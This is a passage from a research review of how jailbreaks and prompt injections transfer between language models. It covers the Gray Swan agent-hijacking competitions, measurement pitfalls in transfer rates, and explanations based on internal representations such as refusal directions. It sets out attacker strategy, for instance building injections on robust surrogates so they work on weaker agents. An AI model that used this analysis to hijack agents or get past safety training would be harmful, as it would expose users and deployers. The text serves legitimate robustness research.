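Two models allow a partial check because Dziemian and colleagues added them only after the competition, so no entrant could have tuned an attack on either. Of all the replayed attacks, 16% worked on the first, Gemini 3 Pro, and 35% on the second, a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, which should include these two. If so, they were more than twice as likely as the average attack to work on Gemini 3 Pro. Reuse may explain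 why an attack was tried on Opus, but it doesn't explain why the same attack works on a model that nobody had attacked.

Effort was also uneven, with the 50 most active entrants accounting for about 88% of the activity. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical ones. These attacks present the agent's surroundings as a simulation with a false control panel, and they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks on Opus may likewise contain far fewer than 44 separate ideas. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because most of them drew between 130 and 160 attackers and successes accumulated at a nearly constant rate on each model.

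An earlier and larger Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025, produced broadly the same result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models, with about 62,000 successes. Entrants could talk to the agent as well as plant text. When the organisers replayed the successful attacks on other models, those from the more robust models tended to transfer best. Some weaker models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were susceptible to attacks from almost any source model.

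In the 2025 replay, attacks transferred especially well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Thresholds alone do not predict this family effect. The paper describes GPT-4.5 as about ten times larger than GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly harder to break.

The news site The Decoder reports success rates on individual models in 2025 of 1.5% to 6.7%. If a single threshold determined success, these rates would imply that 22% of attacks transfer in the hardest direction and 100% in the easiest. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou, one of the organisers, says that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred. The upper end is well below the predicted 100%, as one would expect given that individual attacks are unreliable.

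Reused attacks can make a model look like a good source of transferable attacks, as with OpenAI's o3. Attacks that worked on o3 were among those that transferred best, but o3 joined late, when entrants already had attacks that worked on other models. The organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate on o3. It probably inflated the transfer rate from o3 too, since any attack brought over from another model was already known to work on more than one model once it succeeded on o3.

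*CounterSteer* reaches the opposite conclusion about transfer from a different challenge, in which teams could send the same e-mail to two models. An attack that had beaten one model beat the other in only 44 of 307 cases (14.3%), and *CounterSteer* calls such attacks model-specific. But this figure pools the two directions of transfer, so it is compatible with two different explanations. Of the 285 distinct e-mails that beat at least one model, 22 beat both. If all 285 had beaten one model and only those 22 had beaten the other, the pooled rate would still be 14.3%, and a single threshold would explain it perfectly. If each model had been beaten by about half of the e-mails, the rate would be the same, but the attacks really would be specific to one model.

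Finding attacks on the most robust model also takes more attempts. Korgul and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop injections against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. At the competition's success rates, the attacker would need about 200 attempts for each success on Opus, compared with 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra attempts make sense for someone who wants a single text that works on many agents, or who does not know which agent will read it. An attacker with only a weak open model has to rely on attacks passing from weaker models to more robust ones, which is less likely to work.

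### Later rounds

Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter but has run it more often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public contest to find injections that work on agents in software that companies ship. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models.

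The gap between robust and weak models has not closed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a November 2026 challenge on 24 models, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the strongest model, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the weakest. The highest rate was about 38 times the lowest, compared with 17 times in the competition that included Opus 4.5, although the two contests used different tasks. If each model had a single threshold of attack strength above which it broke, fewer than 3% of the attacks that work on Nemotron would work on GPT-6.1 Terra. But these success rates were measured on each model separately, and only a new replay could show whether attacks that work on the strongest models still work on most of the others.

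## How transfer is measured, and why reported rates disagree

A replay records whether each attack worked on the surrogate and on the target. Researchers calculate a "transfer rate" from these records in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same data.

### Four measures of the same attacks

Suppose an attacker builds 100 attacks on a surrogate, each for a different harmful request, and tries each once on both models.

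| | Worked on the target | Failed on the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on the surrogate | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Failed on the surrogate | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The unconditional rate is the share of all attacks that work on the target, here 12%. Mitra (2026) used this measure in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. Mitra built a collection of jailbreaks against each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models, using an evolutionary search, and then ran every jailbreak on the other three generations, including those that had failed on the model they were built against.

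The joint rate is the share of all attacks that work on both models, here 9%. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used it to study attacks that pass from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned versions. The joint rate can't exceed the success rate on the surrogate, so a poor optimiser lowers it even if every attack that works on the surrogate transfers.

The conditional rate counts only attacks that worked on the surrogate. Of those 60 attacks, 9 also worked on the target, a rate of 15%. An attacker can test attacks on the surrogate first and discard the failures, so this is the rate they can expect for the attacks they send to the target. Of the 40 attacks that failed on the surrogate, only 3 (7.5%) worked on the target, so attacks that worked on the surrogate were twice as likely to transfer.

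Hofer and colleagues used a conditional measure, so the right comparison for their 24.7% on Qwen3-32B is the 61.3% that the selected injections achieved on Qwen3-4B. Comparing it with the 23.0% for all single-task injections would wrongly suggest that the attacks were no less effective on the larger model.

A rank-based measure shows how well results on the surrogate predict results on the target. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) uses the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random attack that works on the target scored higher on the surrogate than a random attack that fails on the target, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The example gives 0.59 if the only scores are "worked" and "failed".

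AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. If only one attack in 100 worked on the target, and it was the strongest on the surrogate, the AUROC would be 1 but the unconditional transfer rate would be 1%.

The choice of denominator does not fully explain why some reported rates disagree. Zou and colleagues counted every request in 2023 and got GPT-3.5 to comply with almost half of them. Hofer and colleagues used the measure that should give higher transfer rates, and still got less than 2% on GPT-5. Mitra's rates also stay low under a different measure. The jailbreaks evolved on Gemma 3 worked on that model 33.7% of the time and on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time. Even if every success on Gemma 4 came from a jailbreak that had worked on Gemma 3, the conditional rate would be about 7%.

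### Requests that need no attack

Suppose the target in the example answers 4 of the 100 requests without an attack, and still answers them when the attack is added. Removing those four requests from the test lowers the unconditional rate from 12% to 8%. The effect on the conditional rate depends on how many of the four are among the nine attacks that worked on both models. At least one must be, because only three of the target's successes came from attacks that failed on the surrogate. The corrected conditional rate is therefore between 9% (5 out of 56) and 14% (8 out of 59). A reader can't make this correction to a published rate without knowing how the target responded to each request without the attack.

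Some researchers remove such cases in advance. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* leaves them out of its maps of which suffixes work on which requests. The equivalent for images is to test only on pictures that every model labels correctly before the attack.

Mitra measured the baseline separately by sending 400 plain requests to each model, and the comparison is unflattering to the attacks:

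| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks evolved on other generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 5.2% | 4.7–7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 11.3% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 4.6% | 1.4–2.8% |

On the two newer models, jailbreaks from another generation worked less well than plain requests. The comparison is rough because the evolved collections cover a different mix of topics from the plain requests. Some of the jailbreaks also encode the request, for example in Base64, which may stop a model from understanding it.

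A high baseline can also mean that the "harmful" requests are harmless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 requests from an earlier evaluation, in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Such requests inflate the apparent transfer between any two models.

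### One reply or the best of many

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. If an attack has a 15% chance on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

One paper could report 15% and another 80% for the same attack on the same model.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this flaw. In it, GCG had a success rate of 31% on Llama 2-13B and a rival method had 89%, but GCG was scored on one reply per request and the rival on the best of 392. With 392 replies, even a 1% chance per reply gives at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 plain requests to Llama 2-7B, drew 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies very random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods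 in the earlier evaluation had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, although with a different judge.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real tries often aren't, as the Gray Swan benchmark results on Claude Opus 4.5 showed. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers tried to make an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, and making 25 tries instead of one raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. Researchers therefore have to run repeated tries rather than calculate the success rate from a single try.

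Attacks with similar average success rates can also differ in how many tasks they work on. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly against GPT-5, its single-task and universal injections had nearly the same average success rate. But over four separate optimisation runs, the universal injections succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, compared with about 14% for the single-task ones.

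Angell and colleagues draw ten replies to every prompt from both the surrogate and the target. On the surrogate, they average the judge's scores to measure how strong an attack is. On the target, they keep only the highest score and count a success if it is at least 0.5. Using the highest score suits an attacker who can send the same text ten times, but not one who gets a single chance with a planted e-mail.

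Random variation can also make two models look less alike than they are. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, drew 20 replies per prompt and compared how often each prompt broke each model. Even two identical models would not match perfectly on 20 replies, so they divided the correlation r between two models by

√(ρₐ ρᵦ),

where ρₐ and ρᵦ are the reliabilities of the two models' results, meaning how well each would correlate with a fresh set of 20 replies from the same model. If both reliabilities are 0.9, a measured correlation of 0.81 becomes 0.9.

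For pairs of models built on the same pretrained model and differing only in the order of later training examples, the corrected correlation was 0.984. In the same pairs, only 75.0% of the prompts that broke one model at least 90% of the time also broke the other that often. The second figure is lower mainly because of the cut-off, since a prompt that works 90% of the time on one model and 85% on the other counts as a failure to transfer. A conditional rate of 75% can therefore be close to the maximum possible on a given test.

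Some attacks selected because they worked on the surrogate will have worked only by chance, which makes the surrogate's measured success rate too high and exaggerates the drop in success on the target. In one comparison, Chang and colleagues avoided this by using half of the surrogate's replies to choose the most effective prompts and the other half to score them.

### What the judge counts as success

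The simplest judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. But a model can answer a jailbreak with nonsense, a harmless story or advice too vague to use. Mitra counted every non-refusal in the first version of the Gemma study and corrected this in November 2026 by also requiring harmful content. Jailbreaks from other generations avoided a refusal from Gemma 3 in 44% to 46% of cases but produced harmful content in only 4.5% to 6.7%.

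The old measure overstated success on the original model by a factor of two to three, and on other models by a factor of six to sixteen. A weak judge can therefore make attacks look transferable when they mostly confuse the second model. The corrected figures are also uncertain, because they depend on a small judge model, and a larger one confirmed only 34 of the 46 harmful labels it checked.

StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, includes a stricter judge that scores replies from 0 to 1 on how harmful and helpful they are. Angell and colleagues used it because they had found that weaker judges greatly overstated transfer. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) summarises the original StrongREJECT results as showing that only two of 38 jailbreaks, PAIR and a persuasion-based method, had meaningful success without badly damaging the quality of the answers. Researchers call this loss of quality the "jailbreak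 tax".

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy more in some target models than in others. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to biology and other science questions with known answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at length. Many of the jailbreaks used ciphers, some of which the weaker model couldn't decode. *JailMeter* (2026) also reports that attacks can succeed less often on small models because these models fail to follow complicated jailbreak instructions. An attack may therefore get a more useful answer from the target than from the surrogate, and a judge that only checks for refusals wouldn't detect the difference.

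Errors by the judge do the most damage when transfer is rare. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Take a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. On a surrogate with a true rate of 60%, it reports 56%, which is close. On a target with a true rate of 2%, it reports 6.7%, and most of the successes it counts are mistakes.

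Hofer and colleagues' results show this effect. They used GPT-5-mini to judge injections during the search, then used AgentDojo to check what the agent had actually done. AgentDojo confirmed 52.3% of the successes GPT-5-mini reported on Qwen3-4B but only 29.4% on GPT-5, where real successes were rarer. Their published success rates come from AgentDojo's check, so they don't contain this error.

Jailbreak studies usually have no such check and need people to label a sample of replies. The judge used in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* matched human labels 98.65% of the time. Chang and colleagues' judge did much worse. It put the average share of non-refusals at 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. A judge's accuracy can also vary by model, so one audit for all models may not be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier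 finding that judges often mistook a particular safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but seldom made this error on other models.

### How much an image may change

The size of the permitted change has a similar effect on image attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first uses the usual test, in which no pixel value may change by more than 16 on a scale of 255 and any wrong label counts as a success. Projected gradient descent, a basic attack that repeats small gradient steps, fooled other classifiers 6.2% of the time on average when built on an ordinary ResNet-50. It fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time when built on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a classifier of a different design. The best of six attacks designed for transfer reached 71.9% from the ResNet-50, so changing the surrogate raised the success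 rate more than changing the attack did.

When Wang and colleagues cut the perturbation limit from 16 to 4, the best attack's average transfer rate fell from 71.9% to 14.3%, although it still fooled its own surrogate 96.4% of the time. They argue that large changes can damage a picture enough to mislead almost any model, whether or not the models share a weakness. The fall could also be explained by decision boundaries lying at slightly different distances in different models, as Tramèr and colleagues found on digits. A control using random noise of the same strength, like the one Liu and colleagues used in 2016, would help to separate the two explanations.

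Requiring a particular wrong label also excludes most successes caused only by general damage to the picture. At the limit of 16, the best attack from the ResNet-50 produced the chosen label only 11.7% of the time. FOA-Attack and FRA-Attack used the same limit, but they had to make the model describe a particular subject, so general damage explains less of their success.

Wang and colleagues also report a normalised rate, which is the success rate of transferred attacks divided by that of white-box attacks on the same target. White-box attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded 32.2% of the time, and attacks built on other adversarially trained models succeeded about 7% of the time, so the normalised rate was about 0.22. This rate distinguishes a target that resists every attack from one that resists only attacks built on other models. Outsiders can't calculate it for closed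 models because they can't run white-box attacks on them.

### Targets that change

Anthropic's filters stopped most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested. If a transferred attack fails on a filtered product, the model behind the filter might still have complied. Researchers therefore need to test models without filters to learn what two models have in common, and the whole product to learn what an attacker can achieve.

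Companies can also change a model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests a silent change to the model as the cause. A single case is weak evidence, since random variation could produce the same result, and an outsider often can't tell the two apart.

Published attacks may also end up in training data. Chang and colleagues used safety data that contained jailbreaks collected from the public, so they removed matching prompts from their test. Otherwise a model might have refused a prompt because it had seen it in training. The attacks in circulation also change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracks how different jailbreaks became dominant during 2023.

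A fixed set of attacks becomes a worse test as it ages, because old attacks can transfer poorly to a newer model that is still easy to break with new ones. CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted old injections much better than its predecessor did. But when American and British government testers wrote new injections for the upgraded model, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 11% to 81%.

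Replaying attacks across model versions can show whether old ones still work, and Mitra's replay is the most systematic of those discussed here. Attacks transferred poorly from older Gemma models to newer ones, possibly because Google had fixed the weaknesses. But attacks evolved on newer models also did poorly on Gemma 1, and patching can't explain that because Google released Gemma 1 before those attacks existed. The four models also differ in size and architecture, and either could limit transfer in both directions. For xAI's Grok models, *REPRO* (2026) reports that old attacks often worked on later versions with little adaptation, but gives no rate.

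Rerunning an old attack method doesn't test the same thing as reusing the text of an old attack, because many methods search for a new attack on each model. *JailMeter* tests 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and reports that newer models in a family were generally harder to break. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilds 30 published attacks and reports that 20 of them succeeded at least half the time on six or more of ten models. These results show that many published methods still work, but they don't show that an attack built on one model works on another.

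Newer versions of a model are sometimes easier to break. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that attack success rose by 8% between two generations of GPT models and by 10% between two of Claude, while it fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that robustness to matched attacks improved greatly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that Fable 5.1 lost most of the gain. An old attack may start working again because the target has become less robust.

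### What a repeatable test records

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes the difficulty of reproducing results to closed models, changing safety policies and random sampling. Researchers can't remove these obstacles, but they can record enough for others to recalculate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define exactly what they measure, make sure the rates they compare measure the same thing, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each target and attack method. They also found that most mistakes can't be corrected afterwards unless the original logs are very detailed.

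For transfer, a useful log would contain:

- the exact text or image of every attack, the surrogate's version, and any limit on the size of the change;
- the target's version, the date, the system prompt, the sampling settings and any filters;
- every reply from both models, including failures, and the target's replies to the same requests without an attack;
- the judge's version and instructions, with a sample of human labels for each target;
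- the success rate of attacks made directly on the target, with the number of tries.

Anyone could use such a log to calculate the unconditional, joint and conditional rates and the AUROC, with the baseline removed and for any number of tries up to the number recorded.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update of a target model on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. It also defines drift as the probability that two successive versions treat the same request differently, for example when the earlier one refuses it and the later one answers. Suppose that, out of 100 attacks, an update makes a model refuse five it used to obey and obey five it used to refuse. The success rate stays the same, but the drift is 10%, and an attacker who reuses the attacks that worked before the update will find that five of them now fail.

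## What two models must share for an attack to work on both

Even a carefully measured transfer rate does not explain why an attack worked on the second model. The case for open surrogates depends on attacks exploiting weaknesses that many models share. The family view implies that an optimised attack mostly exploits quirks of its surrogate and the surrogate's close relatives. Two groups have looked for an explanation in the models' representations, the vectors of internal activations that encode an input. Gupta and colleagues argue that transfer depends on whether the attacker changes the input or the representation. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, by Sarah Ball, Niki Hasrati and colleagues, measures how suffixes move a representation away from refusal.

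### The same function in different coordinates

Gupta and colleagues' proof starts with a network in two parts. The first part, φ, turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers. The second part multiplies those numbers by a list of weights w and adds up the results, so the output is

f(x) = w · φ(x).

They then define a second network that gives the same output for every input but stores its representations in different coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q, so the two changes cancel out.

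If an attacker changes the input by δ, both networks output w · φ(x + δ), so the attack transfers perfectly. Suppose the attacker instead adds δ to the first network's representation, which raises its output by w · δ. Adding the same δ to the second network's representation raises that network's output by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ).

The two effects match for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, meaning both networks apply the same weights to their representations. For example, suppose H = 2 and the first network outputs the first number in its representation, while the second network stores the same information in its second number and outputs that. Adding 1 to the first number in both representations raises the first network's output by 1 but doesn't change the second network's output.

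To find out how much of an attack usually survives, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The strongest attack of a given length on the first network points along w. The share of its effect that remains on the second network is cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This share is negative half the time, in which case the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

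√(2 / (πH)).

For H = 4,096, the representation size in several of the language models tested, that is 1.2%. The chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

An attacker who knew Q could add Q⁻¹δ instead and get the full effect on the second network. The copied attack fails because it is in the wrong coordinates, even though the two networks have the same weakness. An attack on the input avoids this problem because each network converts the input into its own coordinates.

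### What the proof leaves open

The half of the proof about inputs is true by construction, since two networks that compute the same function must respond identically to every input, including an attacked one. Real models compute different functions, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. A theory of transfer has to explain whether such models still agree on attacked inputs, and shared non-robust features are one possible reason they might.

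A retained share as small as 1.2% prevents transfer only if the attacker cannot make up for it with a larger change. The cosine in Demontis and colleagues' formula for input attacks was just as close to zero for ImageNet classifiers, yet untargeted attacks on them transferred well when the distortion was large.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues' test on image classifiers suggests that making the change larger does not help attacks on representations transfer. They trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They used between one and seven of these as surrogates to optimise a single change that would make 20 images of one class look like another chosen class. When they applied the change to the pixels, it worked about as well on the remaining networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. When they applied it to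 the activations at an inner layer, it worked on the surrogates but seldom on the others. A larger change strengthened this attack only on the surrogates, and adding surrogates did not improve transfer. Attacks at the first layer they tried occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

This is their best-controlled experiment because it tested both kinds of attack on the same networks. It is also the easiest case for input attacks, since networks with the same architecture and training data compute nearly the same function. Targeted attacks built on a single surrogate almost never transferred between ImageNet networks of different designs.

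For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A model normally looks up a vector for each token it receives. A soft prompt skips the lookup and puts optimised vectors, 80 in this study, directly before those for the user's request. Only someone running the model can do this. The researchers optimised soft prompts on eight Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then tested each prompt on the other models whose vectors had the same length. The prompts almost never made another model's answers more harmful.

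This test has two problems. The optimisation was unstable, and results on the surrogate varied widely over five runs, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions. They also did not run a text attack on the same eight models, and instead compared their results with the suffixes that Zou and colleagues transferred from Vicuna to commercial chatbots in 2023. Hofer and colleagues moved injections from Qwen to GPT-5 and Claude and found that newer text suffixes often fail between independently trained models too, so putting an attack in the input is not enough to make it transfer.

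Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, giving them 13 versions including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on other versions as on the one they were optimised for.

The researchers ran the same 100 texts through each model and compared the models' representations using two measures. The average cosine between two models' vectors for the same text was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for independently trained models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which texts each model represents as similar, and rotating all of one model's vectors does not change it. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions and between about 0.4 and 0.99 for the independent models. Some independent models therefore had a high CKA but a cosine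 near zero, as one would expect if they arranged texts in the same way but in rotated coordinates, which the proof assumes.

### Why image jailbreaks fail and text ones transfer

Gupta and colleagues' last experiments address the failure of image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues reported. They first tested text attacks on 16 vision-language models, each of which joins a vision encoder to a language model through a small network. They optimised GCG suffixes on two surrogate models at a time and tried them on the other 14, without showing any model an image. A single suffix could succeed on every request to one target and on none to another. Transfer seemed stronger when the target had the same language model as the surrogates, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference. Because the models saw no images, this was in effect a test of transfer between language models, and it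 showed a family effect much like the one Hofer and colleagues found.

They explain the difference between text and images by arguing that an image reaches the language model much as a soft prompt does. The language model receives only vectors from the connecting network, not pixels, and every vision-language model has its own connecting network. In their measurements, no two models represented the same images similarly just after this network, but models with the same language model represented them very similarly by the final layer.

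They then optimised the connecting network's output vectors instead of the pixels. These attacks transferred, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that the connection between vision and language is the barrier. Soft prompts enter the language model at the same point but failed to transfer. The two results are compatible if the attacks moved between systems with the same or closely related language models, whereas most soft prompts had to move between unrelated ones.

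The weak point is classing images as representations. Any vision-language model can take pixels as input, just as it takes text. If two such models computed the same function of text and images, the proof would imply that image jailbreaks also transfer perfectly between them. The failure of image jailbreaks to transfer shows that the models respond differently to optimised images, and reclassifying the images does not explain why.

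Some image attacks do transfer, including the CLIP-based ones that made closed models misdescribe pictures. Gupta and colleagues reply that successful image attacks usually have a narrower aim than a universal jailbreak. But *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports universal jailbreak images, each optimised on one surrogate, that worked on models from other families and, to a lesser extent, on closed ones. The accompanying text alone accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on one open target, but the image clearly contributed on others. When the researchers removed the constraints on the image, it still worked on the surrogate but mostly stopped transferring, which they attribute to overfitting. If they are right, models share some weaknesses to images, but an unconstrained optimiser usually finds a weakness specific to its surrogate.

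### How suffixes move a model away from refusal

If attacks on text exploit a common weakness, the obvious candidate is how models represent refusal. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Researchers find this refusal direction by taking the average activations on harmful prompts and subtracting the average on harmless ones. Adding the direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

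Ball and colleagues used this direction to study GCG on four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts, then tried every suffix on the 99 prompts it was not made for. That gave 990,000 combinations per model. They defined three measures:

- Refusal connectivity is how far a prompt's activations point along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
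- Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that quantity.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

In a model with only two activations, suppose the refusal direction has length 1 and points along the first axis. If a suffix moves a prompt from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

Ball and colleagues then fitted regressions that use all three measures together to predict whether a suffix works. The table converts their results into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each entry is the factor by which the odds change when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages. The last column instead gives the share of variation the measures explain.

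| Model attacked | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.28 | 21 | 1.3 | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.01 | 32 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.25 | 37 | 0.8 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.84 (not significant) | 2.9 | 1.7 | 19% |

Suffix push was the strongest predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity was a stronger predictor. Multiplying the odds of success by 21 would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. Orthogonal shift was positively associated with success on all four models when considered alone, but its effect became slightly negative on two of them when the regression included the other measures.

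Similarity of meaning between prompts mattered much less. A suffix made for one request worked better on requests about similar things, but this similarity explained at most 5% of the variation in success, and less than 1% when the researchers measured it with a separate sentence model.

These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also tried changing the measures deliberately. When they reworded requests, versions less aligned with the refusal direction were slightly easier to jailbreak (correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). They also altered GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. On Llama 3.2, the best setting for push raised success from 1.4% to 2.1%, and the best for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. The effects are in the predicted direction but small, and picking the best of six settings probably exaggerates the GCG gains.

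### From one model to two

Almost all of this evidence concerns transfer between prompts on one small model. It shows how a successful suffix works, but suffixes could suppress refusal in the same way on two models even if no single suffix worked on both.

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. From Llama to Qwen, each additional standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by 3.8, and the three measures explained 35% of the variation. From Qwen to Llama, so few suffixes worked that no effect in the regression was significant. The push appears to have been measured on the target model. If so, the test does not show whether a suffix that moves Llama far from refusal also moves Qwen far from it.

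That question matters for explaining why suffixes transferred better from Llama to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama. Suffix push could be the "strength" in the threshold account of the similar asymmetry that Dziemian and colleagues found. A suffix that moves Llama far enough to stop it refusing may move Qwen further than necessary. But this explanation holds only if push carries over from one model to the other. Otherwise, the simpler explanation is that Qwen, the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes, is also vulnerable to many suffixes made on other models.

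There is better evidence that different models share the refusal direction itself. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared Llama 3.1-8B, which uses attention to relate each token to earlier ones, with Falcon-Mamba-7B, which instead keeps a running summary of the text. They gave both models the same prompts and calculated the single rotation that best aligned the models' representations. They chose a rotation because a more flexible map could create a match that was not there.

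After this rotation, a detector for harmful prompts trained on Llama worked almost as well on Falcon-Mamba as one trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. When they calculated the rotation from mismatched prompts, the detector did worse than guessing. They also removed Llama's rotated refusal direction from Falcon-Mamba's activations, which raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from 10.5% to 44.0%. The share was 41.5% when they removed Falcon-Mamba's own direction and 9.0% when they removed a random one. The result was less clear on a third type of model, RWKV-6, where removing a random direction raised the share from 3.0% to 32.3% and removing Llama's direction raised it to 54.7%.

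Bosco and Srinivasan's results thus offer some support in real models for the proof's picture of rotated coordinates, at least for harm and refusal. They also cite earlier work in which a direction copied without a rotation did not transfer, as Gupta and colleagues would predict. But they changed the target's activations directly, which an attacker cannot do to a closed model, and they did not test whether a text attack optimised on one model worked on the other.

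*AnchorRep* compares how similarly two models represent harmful prompts, as measured by CKA, with how well GCG suffixes transfer between them. Among models of the same family, suffixes transferred better when the representations were more similar (a rank correlation of 0.91), but between families the correlation was −0.34. Overall similarity is therefore not enough to predict transfer, perhaps because differences in safety training matter more between families.

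The paper also tests whether similarity causes transfer, by training Mistral-7B to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. The success rate of transferred suffixes fell from 36% to about 1%, but the training also strengthened refusal directly. When the researchers used only the refusal training, transfer fell to zero, even though the two models' representations of harmful prompts were twice as similar as under the full training (a CKA of 0.58 instead of 0.28). Making the representations less similar was therefore not necessary to stop the attacks. Its main benefit was that the model refused fewer harmless requests.

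### What larger models could settle

None of these tests of refusal or soft prompts used a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues suggest that representations may become more alike as models grow, which might allow even attacks on representations to transfer. Consistent with this idea, Angell and colleagues found a closer link between similarity and transfer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. *VERS* (2026) reports that a direction found in Qwen3-1.7B that shortens reasoning and reduces expressions of doubt had the same effect on Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. The researchers had to fit a map to each larger model and adjust the strength, and the direction is unrelated to refusal. Still, the result shows that related models can share some internal structure even when one is more than a hundred times larger than the other.

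An experiment on several large open-weight models from different developers, such as Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120B, could settle whether attacks exploit a common weakness or quirks. Researchers would optimise suffixes on each model, run them on all the others, and record the suffix push on both the surrogate and the target. If the weakness is common, a larger push on the surrogate should predict a larger push and more success on the target, even after accounting for how easily the target breaks in general. This relationship should disappear outside the surrogate's family if attacks exploit quirks.

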